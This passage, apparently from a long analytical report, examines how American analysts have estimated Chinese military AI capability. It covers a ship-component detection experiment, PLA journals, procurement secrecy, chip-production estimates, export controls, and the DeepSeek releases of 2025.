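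Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, used it to try building the model and measuring its performance, which procurement records don't allow. They first reviewed 76 papers on detecting ships with AI. Nearly all the methods looked for whole ships, so marking particular components was unusual and suggested an interest in targeting.

They then trained YOLOv8, a free and widely used object-detection model small enough to run on a drone, on 557 of the images and tested it on the other 51. Their main measure was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the right objects with fewer false alarms. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered.

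The model scored 0.926 on the 51 test images, which would be good enough for many targeting tasks. But those images, like the training images, were press photographs and Google Earth screenshots. For a harder test, the researchers built a computer-generated destroyer at sea and viewed it from many angles, as a small drone or a satellite might.

| Test images | Mean average precision | Recall (share of components found) | Precision (share of detections that were right) |
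|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own test images | 0.926 | not given | not given |
| Synthetic ship, all angles | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic ship, oblique angles | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Synthetic ship, satellite-like angles | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

From the satellite-like angles, the model would find about 18 of every 100 radars and launchers and raise one or two false alarms. Gupta and colleagues thought it unlikely that any military would field such a model. Part of the drop may have occurred because computer-generated pictures look different from photographs, in which case the model would do better on a real ship. The researchers had also squeezed every training image into a square, which distorted the shapes.

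The experiment is good evidence that someone with public images, free software and modest hardware can build a weak detector for Aegis components. The researchers expected that adding a few real drone images could make it strong. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the PLA, because nothing is known about the dataset's origin except that the account name pointed to ShanghaiTech University. The researchers listed a university scientist, a naval computer scientist and a student hoping to impress defence employers as equally possible creators. Their view that the dataset was probably published by accident is also a guess.

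They still called this kind of analysis a potentially useful predictor of China's "machine-learning arsenal", and recommended it for net assessment. They argued that because everyone uses much the same public models, an analyst who has a rival's data can largely reproduce the rival's system. But if data makes the difference, the dataset lacked the photographs that matter, which are those Chinese ships, drones and satellites have taken of American destroyers. A fielded system would also have to find the ship in a large ocean, track it and pass its position to a weapon, none of which the study tested.

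The method is still promising for net assessment. An assessor could vary the training data, weather and viewing angle to see which matters most, or test whether a cheap disguise over the radar defeats the detector. The results would be useful to the American navy no matter who made the dataset.

### Reading the PLA's journals

RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties. It also draws on newspaper articles and statements by senior officers. Reading a hundred articles closely is worse than counting thousands of procurement notices for measuring quantity, but better for learning what officers think the technology is for and what worries them.

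The main theme was the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Engineers wrote about recognising jamming, classifying radar signals, tracking ships, guiding missiles and planning strikes. They wanted to combine data from land, sea, air and space, coordinate swarms of drones, and keep communications working under attack. The PLA's official newspaper ran one or two articles a month on AI in kill chains. Logistics was the other common subject, especially automated warehouses and predicting equipment failures.

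These articles were fairly open about weaknesses. They cited a lack of real-world data, particularly for underwater sensing and air combat, and officers who did not understand AI well enough to use it. They also warned of hacked models, faked signals and commanders who see only the information an AI system selects for them. They said little about some other subjects, such as AI escaping human control or causing a crisis to escalate. Wang and colleagues thought these might be blind spots. They might also be topics that PLA authors discuss elsewhere or prefer not to discuss in public.

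The most important finding is the gap between what the papers discuss and what the PLA is known to do. The researchers could match the papers on warehouses with news reports from several parts of China that units were using AI. They found only conceptual discussion of faster kill chains and cooperating AI systems, with no published results from operations. The closest was a state television programme in January 2026, which reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested swarm software on real drones and that one operator could control more than 200 of them. The programme described a test, not an operation, and the broadcaster had good reason to flatter the PLA.

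The PLA may be using AI in its warehouses while only studying it for combat, or it may be using AI in both and publicising only the warehouses. Journal articles can't show which is true. The admitted shortage of combat data fits the first explanation somewhat better, but an intelligence agency would want a source inside an operational unit.

### Secrecy, ambition and the chance of deception

The obvious objection to this evidence is that the important contracts are secret. About a quarter of the 66,207 records in *Harnessed Lightning* were marked "confidential" or "secret", and for those the PLA published little beyond a title. More than half of the notices setting out technical requirements were classified, compared with only about 12% of the award notices, so the PLA seems to hide what it needs more carefully than what it has bought. There must also be programmes for which it published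 nothing.

Researchers reply that public contracts still set a minimum, because a unit that openly buys drone-swarm equipment is at least trying out drone swarms. Contracts can therefore show that the PLA is doing something, but not how much, as the $1.6 billion shows, and they can't support a claim that the PLA is *not* doing something. In the New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*, for example, an Nvidia spokesman argued that the PLA could not be relying on the company's chips, because procurement records mentioned far fewer than the 100,000 or more that advanced AI systems typically use. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the same small numbers would appear if the PLA rented computing power or bought chips through companies that don't publish tenders.

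Academic papers describe more than anyone will build, because academics choose topics that win grants and promotions. Analysts can partly correct for this by looking for the same idea in a paper, then a request for bids, then a contract award, then an exercise or a parade. Fedasiuk and colleagues, for example, found that the share of PLA-sponsored papers about recognising military targets was rising each year, and they also found a small number of contracts for target recognition. The papers and contracts together are better evidence than either would be alone, but they are not evidence of a working weapon.

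Patents are probably the weakest of the three as a measure of ability. For years Chinese local governments paid companies and universities to file them, which rewarded volume over quality. In 2021 the national patent office told local governments to phase out the payments by 2025. Analysts can get a better measure by counting only patents that were granted, that other inventors cite, or that the owner also paid to register abroad. Procurement studies use patents for a narrower and more reliable purpose, checking a contractor's experience. If a little-known company wins a contract for satellite software, its patents help to establish whether it has ever worked on satellites.

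Authors may also write to impress superiors or mislead foreigners. Faking the whole procurement system would be hard, because 3,789 organisations appeared as bidders in the 2023 and 2024 award notices, and many of them would notice if the contracts were fake. Researchers can also check awards against the winners' own press releases, as CSET did in some cases. Planting a single paper or dataset would be much easier, which is one more reason for caution about *Zhousidun*. Exaggeration is a more ordinary danger than deliberate deception, since a company may call its product "intelligent" simply to sell it.

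### The sources begin to close

China made this work harder from about 2021. Its Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021, gave officials broad grounds for restricting data that might harm national security. Over the next two years, services that sell Chinese company records began limiting access from abroad, and the financial data provider Wind stopped supplying some data to foreign clients. In April 2023 CNKI, the largest database of Chinese academic writing, suspended foreign access to material including dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks.

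Analysts use company records to discover that a supplier that looks private belongs to a missile-maker. Dissertations often describe methods and equipment in more detail than journal articles do, and they name supervisors and laboratories, which helps analysts link civilian universities to military projects. So the restrictions did the most damage to analysts' ability to link documents to institutions. Journal articles remained easier to get, as RAND's study shows.

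The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that American think tanks' studies of sensitive Chinese practices had helped prompt China to restrict foreign access to some databases. If so, publishing a successful study makes the next one harder. An intelligence agency can avoid that problem by keeping its findings secret, but then nobody outside the agency can check them.

Probasco and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the PLA procurement requests they had studied were no longer accessible online. They gave no reason, and the PLA may have removed the documents deliberately or just cleared out expired notices. They quoted from the requests without citing them, partly because the documents were sensitive, and invited readers with questions to get in touch. In 2021, by contrast, CSET put its raw contract data online for anyone to use. The later study is based on far more documents, but outsiders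 can check much less of it.

Analysts have adapted by saving documents early. *Harnessed Lightning* already cited archived copies of many Chinese web pages. Analysts also buy data from companies that kept their own collections, and use language models to sort and translate many more documents than a small team could read. These methods cannot recover records that nobody saved. Trends are also now harder to interpret, because a fall in the number of public AI notices could mean that the PLA is buying less or that it is hiding more.

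### American plans for open-source intelligence

If private researchers can learn this much from public documents, governments could presumably learn more by studying them systematically. In 2020, the year the House Intelligence Committee criticised the agencies' handling of open sources, researchers at CSET proposed a National Science and Technology Analysis Center. It would mainly collect and analyse foreign technical literature, which the agencies tended to treat as a supplement to secret intelligence. SCSP later proposed an open-source organisation and a centre for techno-economic intelligence for a similar purpose.

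The argument for a separate centre is mostly about incentives and access. Agencies built around secret collection tend to give public material less prestige, and their analysts often work in rooms where they cannot freely use the internet. A separate centre could hire people without security clearances, including scientists who read Chinese, and share its translations with universities and companies. The argument against it is that it might duplicate existing work, and that public documents are most valuable when the same analyst can check them against secret ones.

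ODNI and the CIA chose a more modest course than the proposed national centre. In March 2024 they published an open-source strategy for 2024 to 2026 that left the work with the existing agencies. It aimed to coordinate the purchase and sharing of data, manage collection jointly, adopt new tools and train a specialised workforce. Coordination was needed because agencies had been buying the same commercial data separately. Congress kept up some pressure, and in 2025 the House Intelligence Committee set up a subcommittee on open-source intelligence.

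The published strategy had no measurable targets for covering foreign technology, let alone Chinese AI. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many Chinese technical papers the agencies now read, or whether they saved the procurement notices before the originals disappeared.

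## 2022 to 2024: chips, export controls and generative AI

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines needed to make them. Until then American officials had mostly asked what China planned to do with AI. Now they also had to estimate the number of advanced chips China could still buy, smuggle or make.

Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. Officials needed estimates of foreign capability to know whether the lead was growing, but they now had a stake in the results, because a high estimate would mean that their own policy was failing.

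CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the controls targeted the specialised chips used to train large AI models. The first version restricted only chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia, the leading American designer, sold China versions with slower connections. Commerce closed that gap in October 2023. An analyst who counted only banned chips would have missed a year of legal purchases of chips that were nearly as good.

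### How analysts count chips

China's supply consists of what its factories make, what it imports legally, what smugglers bring in and what companies stockpiled earlier. Analysts estimate factory output from wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory prints many copies of a chip design. Each copy is a die. Some dies don't work, and more fail when the factory packages them into finished chips:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × share that work × share that survive packaging ÷ dies per chip

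Citing the newspaper Nikkei, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that China's main chip factories aimed to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years (Chan, 2026). The calculation here starts from the 20,000 figure and assumes that all of those wafers go to large AI dies, that about 80 dies fit on a wafer, and that each finished chip needs two dies, as Huawei's Ascend 910C does. The percentages below are illustrative assumptions.

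| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 80 |
| Share of dies that work (yield) | 20% | 50% |
| Share that survive packaging | 75% | 90% |
| Finished chips a year | 120,000 | 360,000 |

The threefold range comes entirely from two percentages that manufacturers keep secret. The wafer figure could change the estimate even more. Manufacturers usually state capacity per month, and if 20,000 is a monthly figure, the range becomes 1.4 million to 4.3 million. A large share of the wafers would then be used for phone chips, so the true number of AI chips would be lower.

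Yield is low partly because of earlier export controls. The Dutch company ASML can't sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns. Chinese factories instead use older machines and print some layers in several passes, which costs more and ruins more dies. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory, so a company with plenty of working dies may still lack the memory to finish its chips.

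Legal imports are easier to estimate because sellers report revenue and governments issue licences, but a single decision in Washington can change them. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that in January 2026 lawmakers and witnesses criticised the administration's approval of sales of the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. Approval does not require a minimum number of sales, so analysts still have to find out how many chips arrive.

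Analysts estimate chip smuggling from court cases, resellers' advertisements and discrepancies in trade records. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cited trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That would be 100,000 chips at $30,000 each or 50,000 at $60,000. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, and even an accurate count of chips entering China would not include them.

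### The phone that TechInsights took apart

In late August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro. Huawei did not say who had made the main chip. TechInsights, a Canadian company that examines electronics for paying clients, bought one of the phones and took it apart.

In such a teardown, engineers open the chip's package, photograph the die under microscopes, and measure the spacing of its transistors and wires. They then compare the measurements with those of chips whose makers they know. TechInsights concluded within days that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the chip with a 7-nanometre-class process. The number names a generation of technology and no longer describes the size of any part. The October 2022 controls were meant to stop Chinese factories from making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below.

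The teardown was strong evidence that SMIC could make such a chip for a commercial product. This wasn't a complete surprise, because TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022, before the controls. Sullivan said publicly that the government needed to learn more about the phone's chip. The agencies may have already known about it and kept quiet, or they may have learned about it from the teardown, like everyone else.

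Analysts can't tell from a few phones how many good chips SMIC made or how many it threw away. Raimondo told Congress in September that she had no evidence China could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale". That is a weaker claim than a judgment that China could not do it.

AI chips are also harder to make than phone chips because they are bigger. Suppose random defects ruin 30% of phone-sized chips. A chip six times as large works only if all six of its phone-sized parts are free of such defects, which happens about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). Designers can recover some of the loss by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty ones. But an analyst who applied the phone chip's yield to Huawei's AI chips would have greatly overestimated production.

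### The Commerce Department's 200,000

Official chip estimates almost never become public, but one did on 12 June 2025 at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing (*Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget*, 2025). Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls, said Huawei's capacity to produce its Ascend AI chips would be "at or below 200,000" in 2025, according to the news report *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China.

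Kessler called this "our assessment", without saying whether it came from his bureau or the intelligence agencies. He gave an upper limit but no lower limit, probability or level of confidence. It matters which Ascend chip he meant, because the 910C has two dies and the older 910B only one. His bureau had reason to want a low number, since it would suggest that the controls were working. But he told lawmakers not to take comfort in it, and Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) quotes his warning against "a false sense of security".

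Later evidence suggests that Huawei sold more than 200,000 chips that year. Chan cites the market research firm IDC, which found that Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025 and that Huawei accounted for about half of those sales. Huawei therefore sold roughly as much as all its Chinese competitors combined. One of them, Cambricon, was planning to triple its output to 500,000 chips in 2026, which implies about 170,000 in 2025, and several other companies also sold chips. This inference is rough because the plan may fail and market share by revenue can differ from share by number of chips.

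Kessler's figure of 200,000 may still have been a fair estimate of what Chinese factories could make, but it was a poor guide to how many chips Huawei could deliver. In March 2025 Gregory Allen, by then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that Huawei had stockpiled more than two million Ascend dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, despite the controls. He cited government officials who had spoken to his organisation. Two million dies are enough for a million 910C chips before packaging losses, or five times Kessler's figure. When TechInsights opened several 910C chips later that year, it found TSMC dies inside.

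In April 2026 Chan expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips that year. This forecast is for a different chip, so it doesn't establish what happened in 2025, but it is consistent with Kessler's warning that China was catching up quickly. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market. Chan argues that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run but also pushed Beijing to build its own supply chain. If he is right, the controls caused part of the growth that officials were trying to measure.

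### What the yearly reports said

The unclassified reports of these years contain more about chips than about the quality of Chinese language models. The 2022 threat assessment, which predates both the controls and ChatGPT, called China the top threat to American technological competitiveness but gave no measure of its AI. In the 2023 edition, the agencies wrote that China was rapidly improving its AI and its analysis of large datasets, but they gave figures only for chip factories. They forecast that China's share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity would rise from 11% in 2019 to 18% in 2025. The forecast covered all kinds of chips, and the agencies expected China to concentrate on less advanced ones because of the controls.

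By February 2024 the agencies were more specific. They judged that China was making progress on 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining and mobile devices, but would struggle to make the most advanced chips well and in large numbers without extreme ultraviolet machines. TechInsights had found 7-nanometre chips in both kinds of product. The agencies did not name their sources, but a reader of the commercial teardowns could have reached much the same judgement about progress. The forecast about quality and volume would have needed other evidence, and it held up reasonably well.

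The 2024 assessment also mentioned generative AI, mainly as a tool. The agencies wrote that China was experimenting with it in influence operations. They called Chinese companies world leaders in voice and image recognition and in mass surveillance, but did not say how far Chinese language models were behind American ones. By then anyone could test several of those models, so a public comparison was possible.

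The Pentagon's China Military Power Report of 29 November 2022 said that China led in applications such as facial recognition and natural language processing but depended on foreign chip factories and design software. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next day. The claim about language processing quickly became hard to defend, although the point about foreign factories held up much better.

The same edition introduced American readers to "multi-domain precision warfare", a PLA concept for using AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in the American military's networks and then strike them with forces from several services at once. The Pentagon discussed the concept again in 2023 and 2024. These accounts helped readers understand why the PLA wanted AI, but the public editions gave no test results or error rates for the systems meant to find those weak points.

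### The 2024 memorandum on AI

In October 2024 Biden signed the first national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (Biden, 2024) promised actions to "track and counter" adversaries' development and use of AI, but the memorandum's public text contains less about tracking than that phrase suggests.

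In its clearest order on collection, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) gave the National Security Council's staff and ODNI 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities, to get better at identifying foreign intelligence threats to American AI and chip companies. The fact sheet calls collection on such operations a "top-tier intelligence priority". The memorandum also gave ODNI 180 days to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list how foreigners might disrupt them.

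These orders are about what rivals might steal or break, and none required an agency to estimate how good China's best model was. Two economic studies came closer to a comparison. The Council of Economic Advisers was to analyse the market for AI talent at home and abroad, and the National Economic Council was to coordinate an assessment of the American private sector's relative advantage in chips, capital, skilled workers, computing and electricity. The second study would have supplied much of the information a net assessor needs about the American side.

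Biden also ordered the National Security Agency to develop fast, classified tests of how much AI models could help hackers. He told the AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) to test at least two frontier models before release if their makers agreed. Both kinds of testing built skills that could later be used on Chinese models. A secret annex covered countering adversaries' use of AI and may include an order for a capability estimate, which the public text lacks.

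Most of the deadlines fell after Biden left office. The review of intelligence priorities, which had a 90-day deadline, was due two days after Donald Trump's inauguration, and the economic studies in April 2025. The main agencies were to report to the president on their work within 270 days and then yearly for at least five years, but these reports were not meant for the public.

President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The reasons given in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) concern American use of AI, such as "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers. The new memorandum is more direct about foreign AI than NSM-25 was. It orders the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign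 AI technologies that threaten American security or competitiveness, from chips and data to models and applications. The instruction has no deadline or required measure, and the public text doesn't call for an unclassified report.

### Why chips are a loose limit

An analyst can't judge how good a country's models are from even a perfect chip count, because developers can get more from each chip. Chan describes Chinese models that use only part of their network for each piece of text, and others that store numbers less precisely to save memory. Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can also save work. DeepSeek's January 2025 release made many officials take such methods more seriously. Developers are also limited by money. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

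Performance also depends on how a company divides its computing between stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that OpenAI's o1 needed less than 10% as much compute for its reasoning training as GPT-4o needed for pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports that the two models were almost equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on an index of test results that Anthropic uses internally. A small addition of compute therefore went with a large gain in performance. GPT-4.5 was better than both at predicting text but scored only 137.

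Outsiders have trouble estimating compute even for American companies. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). One reply pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

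Anthropic had corrected an outsider before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) reproduced a note from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted after publication. The company had told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Outsiders who believed the prediction about future models had a decent reason to guess high in 2026.

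Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Analysts can infer little about any one model from that total, because it also covers experiments, failed runs and answering customers. Their estimates were still wrong even though they had far more information here than they have for a Chinese laboratory, including occasional corrections from the company.

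Kaplan's figure also changes how to interpret Kessler's. An Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. If a Huawei chip does half as much useful work, the same job takes 58,000, less than a third of the 200,000 that Kessler gave as Huawei's maximum for one year. The lowest official estimate of Chinese production therefore included enough chips for a training run as large as those behind most of 2026's Claude models, if one company could gather the chips and keep them working together.

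A Chinese company with 58,000 chips could not necessarily have built Claude. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, and a rival without Anthropic's methods would get less from the same number of operations. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find better methods. The number of chips a country has limits how many experiments its laboratories can run and how many users or soldiers their models can serve, but it is a much weaker guide to the quality of the country's best model.

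## 2025: DeepSeek and the reorganisation of American assessment

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump began his second term, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers). DeepSeek reported that R1 scored about as well on tests as o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI was then selling, and let anyone download it for free.

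American officials had seldom put a number on their country's lead in AI, and when they or their advisers did, they usually gave it in years. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in December 2023 that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, put the lead at two or three years, but neither he nor Raimondo explained how they had measured it.

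OpenAI gave officials a much shorter figure. Katrina Mulligan, who handles the company's relations with the military and intelligence agencies, said at a conference in June 2025 that her team had briefed senior officials, including some on the National Security Council, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. The team told them it believed OpenAI was four to six months ahead of its competitors (The Washington Times, 2025). R1 came out four months and eight days after OpenAI's model. OpenAI had the timing about right, but it had expected another American laboratory to catch up first.

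The length of the lag depends on which releases an analyst compares. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's September preview of o1, but less than seven weeks after the full version came out in December. By the time R1 appeared, OpenAI had also announced o3, a stronger model that the public could not yet use. If the comparison includes unreleased American models, the lag was longer than four months.

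### What DeepSeek built and what it cost

DeepSeek made R1 from V3, an ordinary chat model it had released in late December 2024. The main method was reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics and programming. According to Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and R1 about as well as OpenAI's o1.

The price attracted more attention than the scores. Institutional Investor gave the widely repeated figure of $6 million worth of computing power. It comes from DeepSeek's paper on V3, which reports 2.788 million hours of chip time and assumes a rent of $2 an hour:

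2.788 million × $2 = $5.6 million

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only V3's final training run. It leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and failed attempts, so it is not comparable to an American company's whole budget. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost about $300,000 more, with similar omissions.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia had made for China. On that many chips, the run takes about two months. Any plausible estimate of China's chip supply would have allowed for 2,000 H800s. An analyst could have counted the chips correctly and still been surprised by how much DeepSeek's engineers got out of them.

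Investors reacted late, on 27 January, a month after V3's release and a week after R1's. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value that day, which Fortune (2025) called the worst single-day loss on record. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025) takes its title from the phrase. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was less impressed and wrote that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older and that its cost was roughly in line with the normal fall in prices. He was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, but his measure of the gap, in months behind a named level of performance, was more useful than the Sputnik comparison.

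### How officials changed their estimates

President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American companies, but said cheaper AI could be a good thing. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) described the administration as being as unprepared as investors. The White House said the National Security Council was reviewing what DeepSeek meant for national security, but the council did not publish its review. The Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek's models "in any capacity", The Cipher Brief reported.

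In June 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that China was perhaps three to six months behind in models and up to two years behind in chip design.

The difference between Schmidt's estimate of two years and Sacks's of six months probably overstates how fast China caught up. The two statements were 13 months apart, so Chinese companies would have had to cover 31 months' worth of American progress in that time, more than twice the American pace. They did close some of the gap, but the rest of the difference probably arose because Schmidt's figure was too high, or because he was thinking of chips and money as well as models. Both administrations also had policies to defend. Raimondo ran the department that enforced export controls, and a long lead suggested the controls were working. Sacks wanted lighter regulation and more exports of American technology, and a close race helped his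 case.

American officials also began making claims about DeepSeek's conduct. In June 2025 a senior official told Reuters that the company was aiding China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*. The official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers. Outsiders can in principle check such records, but a mention in a tender may mean only that a bidder offered to install a free model. The official published no evidence for the claim about intelligence work.

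### Was it an intelligence failure?

It is hard to tell from the public evidence whether the agencies did not know about DeepSeek, knew and failed to warn anyone, or gave a warning that officials ignored.

Plenty of information about DeepSeek was available, and the fullest list is in *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Chinese media had run admiring profiles of the company since 2023 that covered its aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) and even the floor area of a new office. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, was offering AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) towards computing costs. At $2 an hour, the full amount would pay for 17 million hours of chip time, or six training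 runs the size of V3's.

Some of these signs look significant only in hindsight, since many Chinese start-ups got admiring profiles and new offices. DeepSeek's own papers were much better evidence. They had described its methods all along, which is why Institutional Investor argued that R1 should not have surprised anyone. On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's first reasoning model, DeepSeek released a public preview of R1 online. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* had read the V3 paper and written about the company right after New Year, three weeks before R1. Schmidt had changed his mind too, saying in a television interview in mid-December that China had caught up remarkably in six months and naming DeepSeek.

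Some people in government knew of DeepSeek. Pentagon employees were reportedly using its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, said in March 2025 that the White House had been watching the company since about November 2023, when it released its first programming model. Buchanan had his own record to defend, but his claim is plausible.

An article in The Cipher Brief argues that the agencies gave no proper warning, because senior officials of both administrations said they were surprised. Their surprise is weak evidence. Trump's team took office on the day R1 came out and had little time before then to absorb secret briefings on Chinese start-ups. Officials also say they are surprised when they have skimmed or disbelieved a warning. The article concedes that secrecy makes it difficult to know what the agencies understood beforehand.

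A useful warning in the autumn of 2024 would have been something like "a Chinese laboratory will probably match the best public American reasoning model within six months". No such judgment is public, so the claim that agencies failed to warn is reasonable but unproven. The claim that they failed to collect the necessary intelligence is weak, because the most important evidence was free to download.

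Analysts may have been wrong to treat chips as a firm limit. Mike Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told The Washington Times that engineers who cannot get the best equipment look for other solutions and may find some that better-supplied laboratories miss. His commission had already urged Congress to act, making a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI its top recommendation in 2024.

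Studying DeepSeek alone would also be a mistake. At about the same time, three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they said could match or beat o1 on important tests, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. The article suggests that the Chinese government probably coordinated the releases. They could also have come close together because companies were hurrying to finish before the Lunar New Year holiday. In either case, several teams had reached a similar level.

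The Cipher Brief's article also says that American intelligence analysts had to obtain burdensome approvals before contacting American companies, because the agencies treated such contact as "foreign intelligence collection". This made DeepSeek's papers harder to assess, since engineers at OpenAI or Google were among the people best able to judge them. The article proposes easing those rules and having the National Intelligence Council produce regular net assessments of important technologies and present them to the public every year.

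### The judgments published in 2025

ODNI's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) used information available up to 18 March, which gave the agencies eight weeks to take account of R1. Besides the sentence about China's strategy for 2030, the agencies wrote that generative AI was booming in China and that its developers were quickly releasing many new models, as Dille reported in the trade publication MeriTalk. They did not say how good the best Chinese model was or how far it trailed the American leaders, although officials were by then discussing the question on television.

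The agencies were more specific about use. They judged that the PLA likely planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate personas and "enable attack networks", according to BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. The judgment concerns plans, though, and "attack networks" could mean groups of fake accounts or tools for hacking. Readers would need to know which to check the prediction later. The agencies also mentioned Russian deepfakes but did not describe their purpose or effect, as Defense One pointed out.

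The Pentagon did address the gap nine months later, in its China Military Power Report. Its officials wrote that in 2024 Chinese companies and universities had made progress on language and reasoning models, which had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American ones, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*. They attached no probability, presumably because anyone could see the narrowing in test scores. But they didn't say how large the gap was before or after, so their statement could describe a lag that shrank from two years to one or from six months to three.

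The officials listed three military uses for such models: writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions, and tailoring propaganda. The evidence of demand is strongest for propaganda. The previous year's edition noted that Chinese military researchers had complained that the PLA lacked people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing content for foreign audiences, a task language models do well. The officials' only statement about the PLA's actual use of commercial models was that China's policy of linking civilian and military research gives the PLA "an opportunity" to adopt them.

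The Pentagon released the report on 23 December 2025 (Erickson, 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*), almost a year after the end of the period that the sentence describes. If Sacks was right that the gap was three to six months, the delay was two to four times as long as the gap itself, so it mattered more than it would for a count of submarines. During that time, Chinese companies had released several generations of models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 in July, and CAISI had published its own tests of DeepSeek's models in the autumn. Congress learned from the report that the gap had narrowed in 2024, but not whether it had continued to narrow in 2025.

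### The Office of Net Assessment closes and reopens

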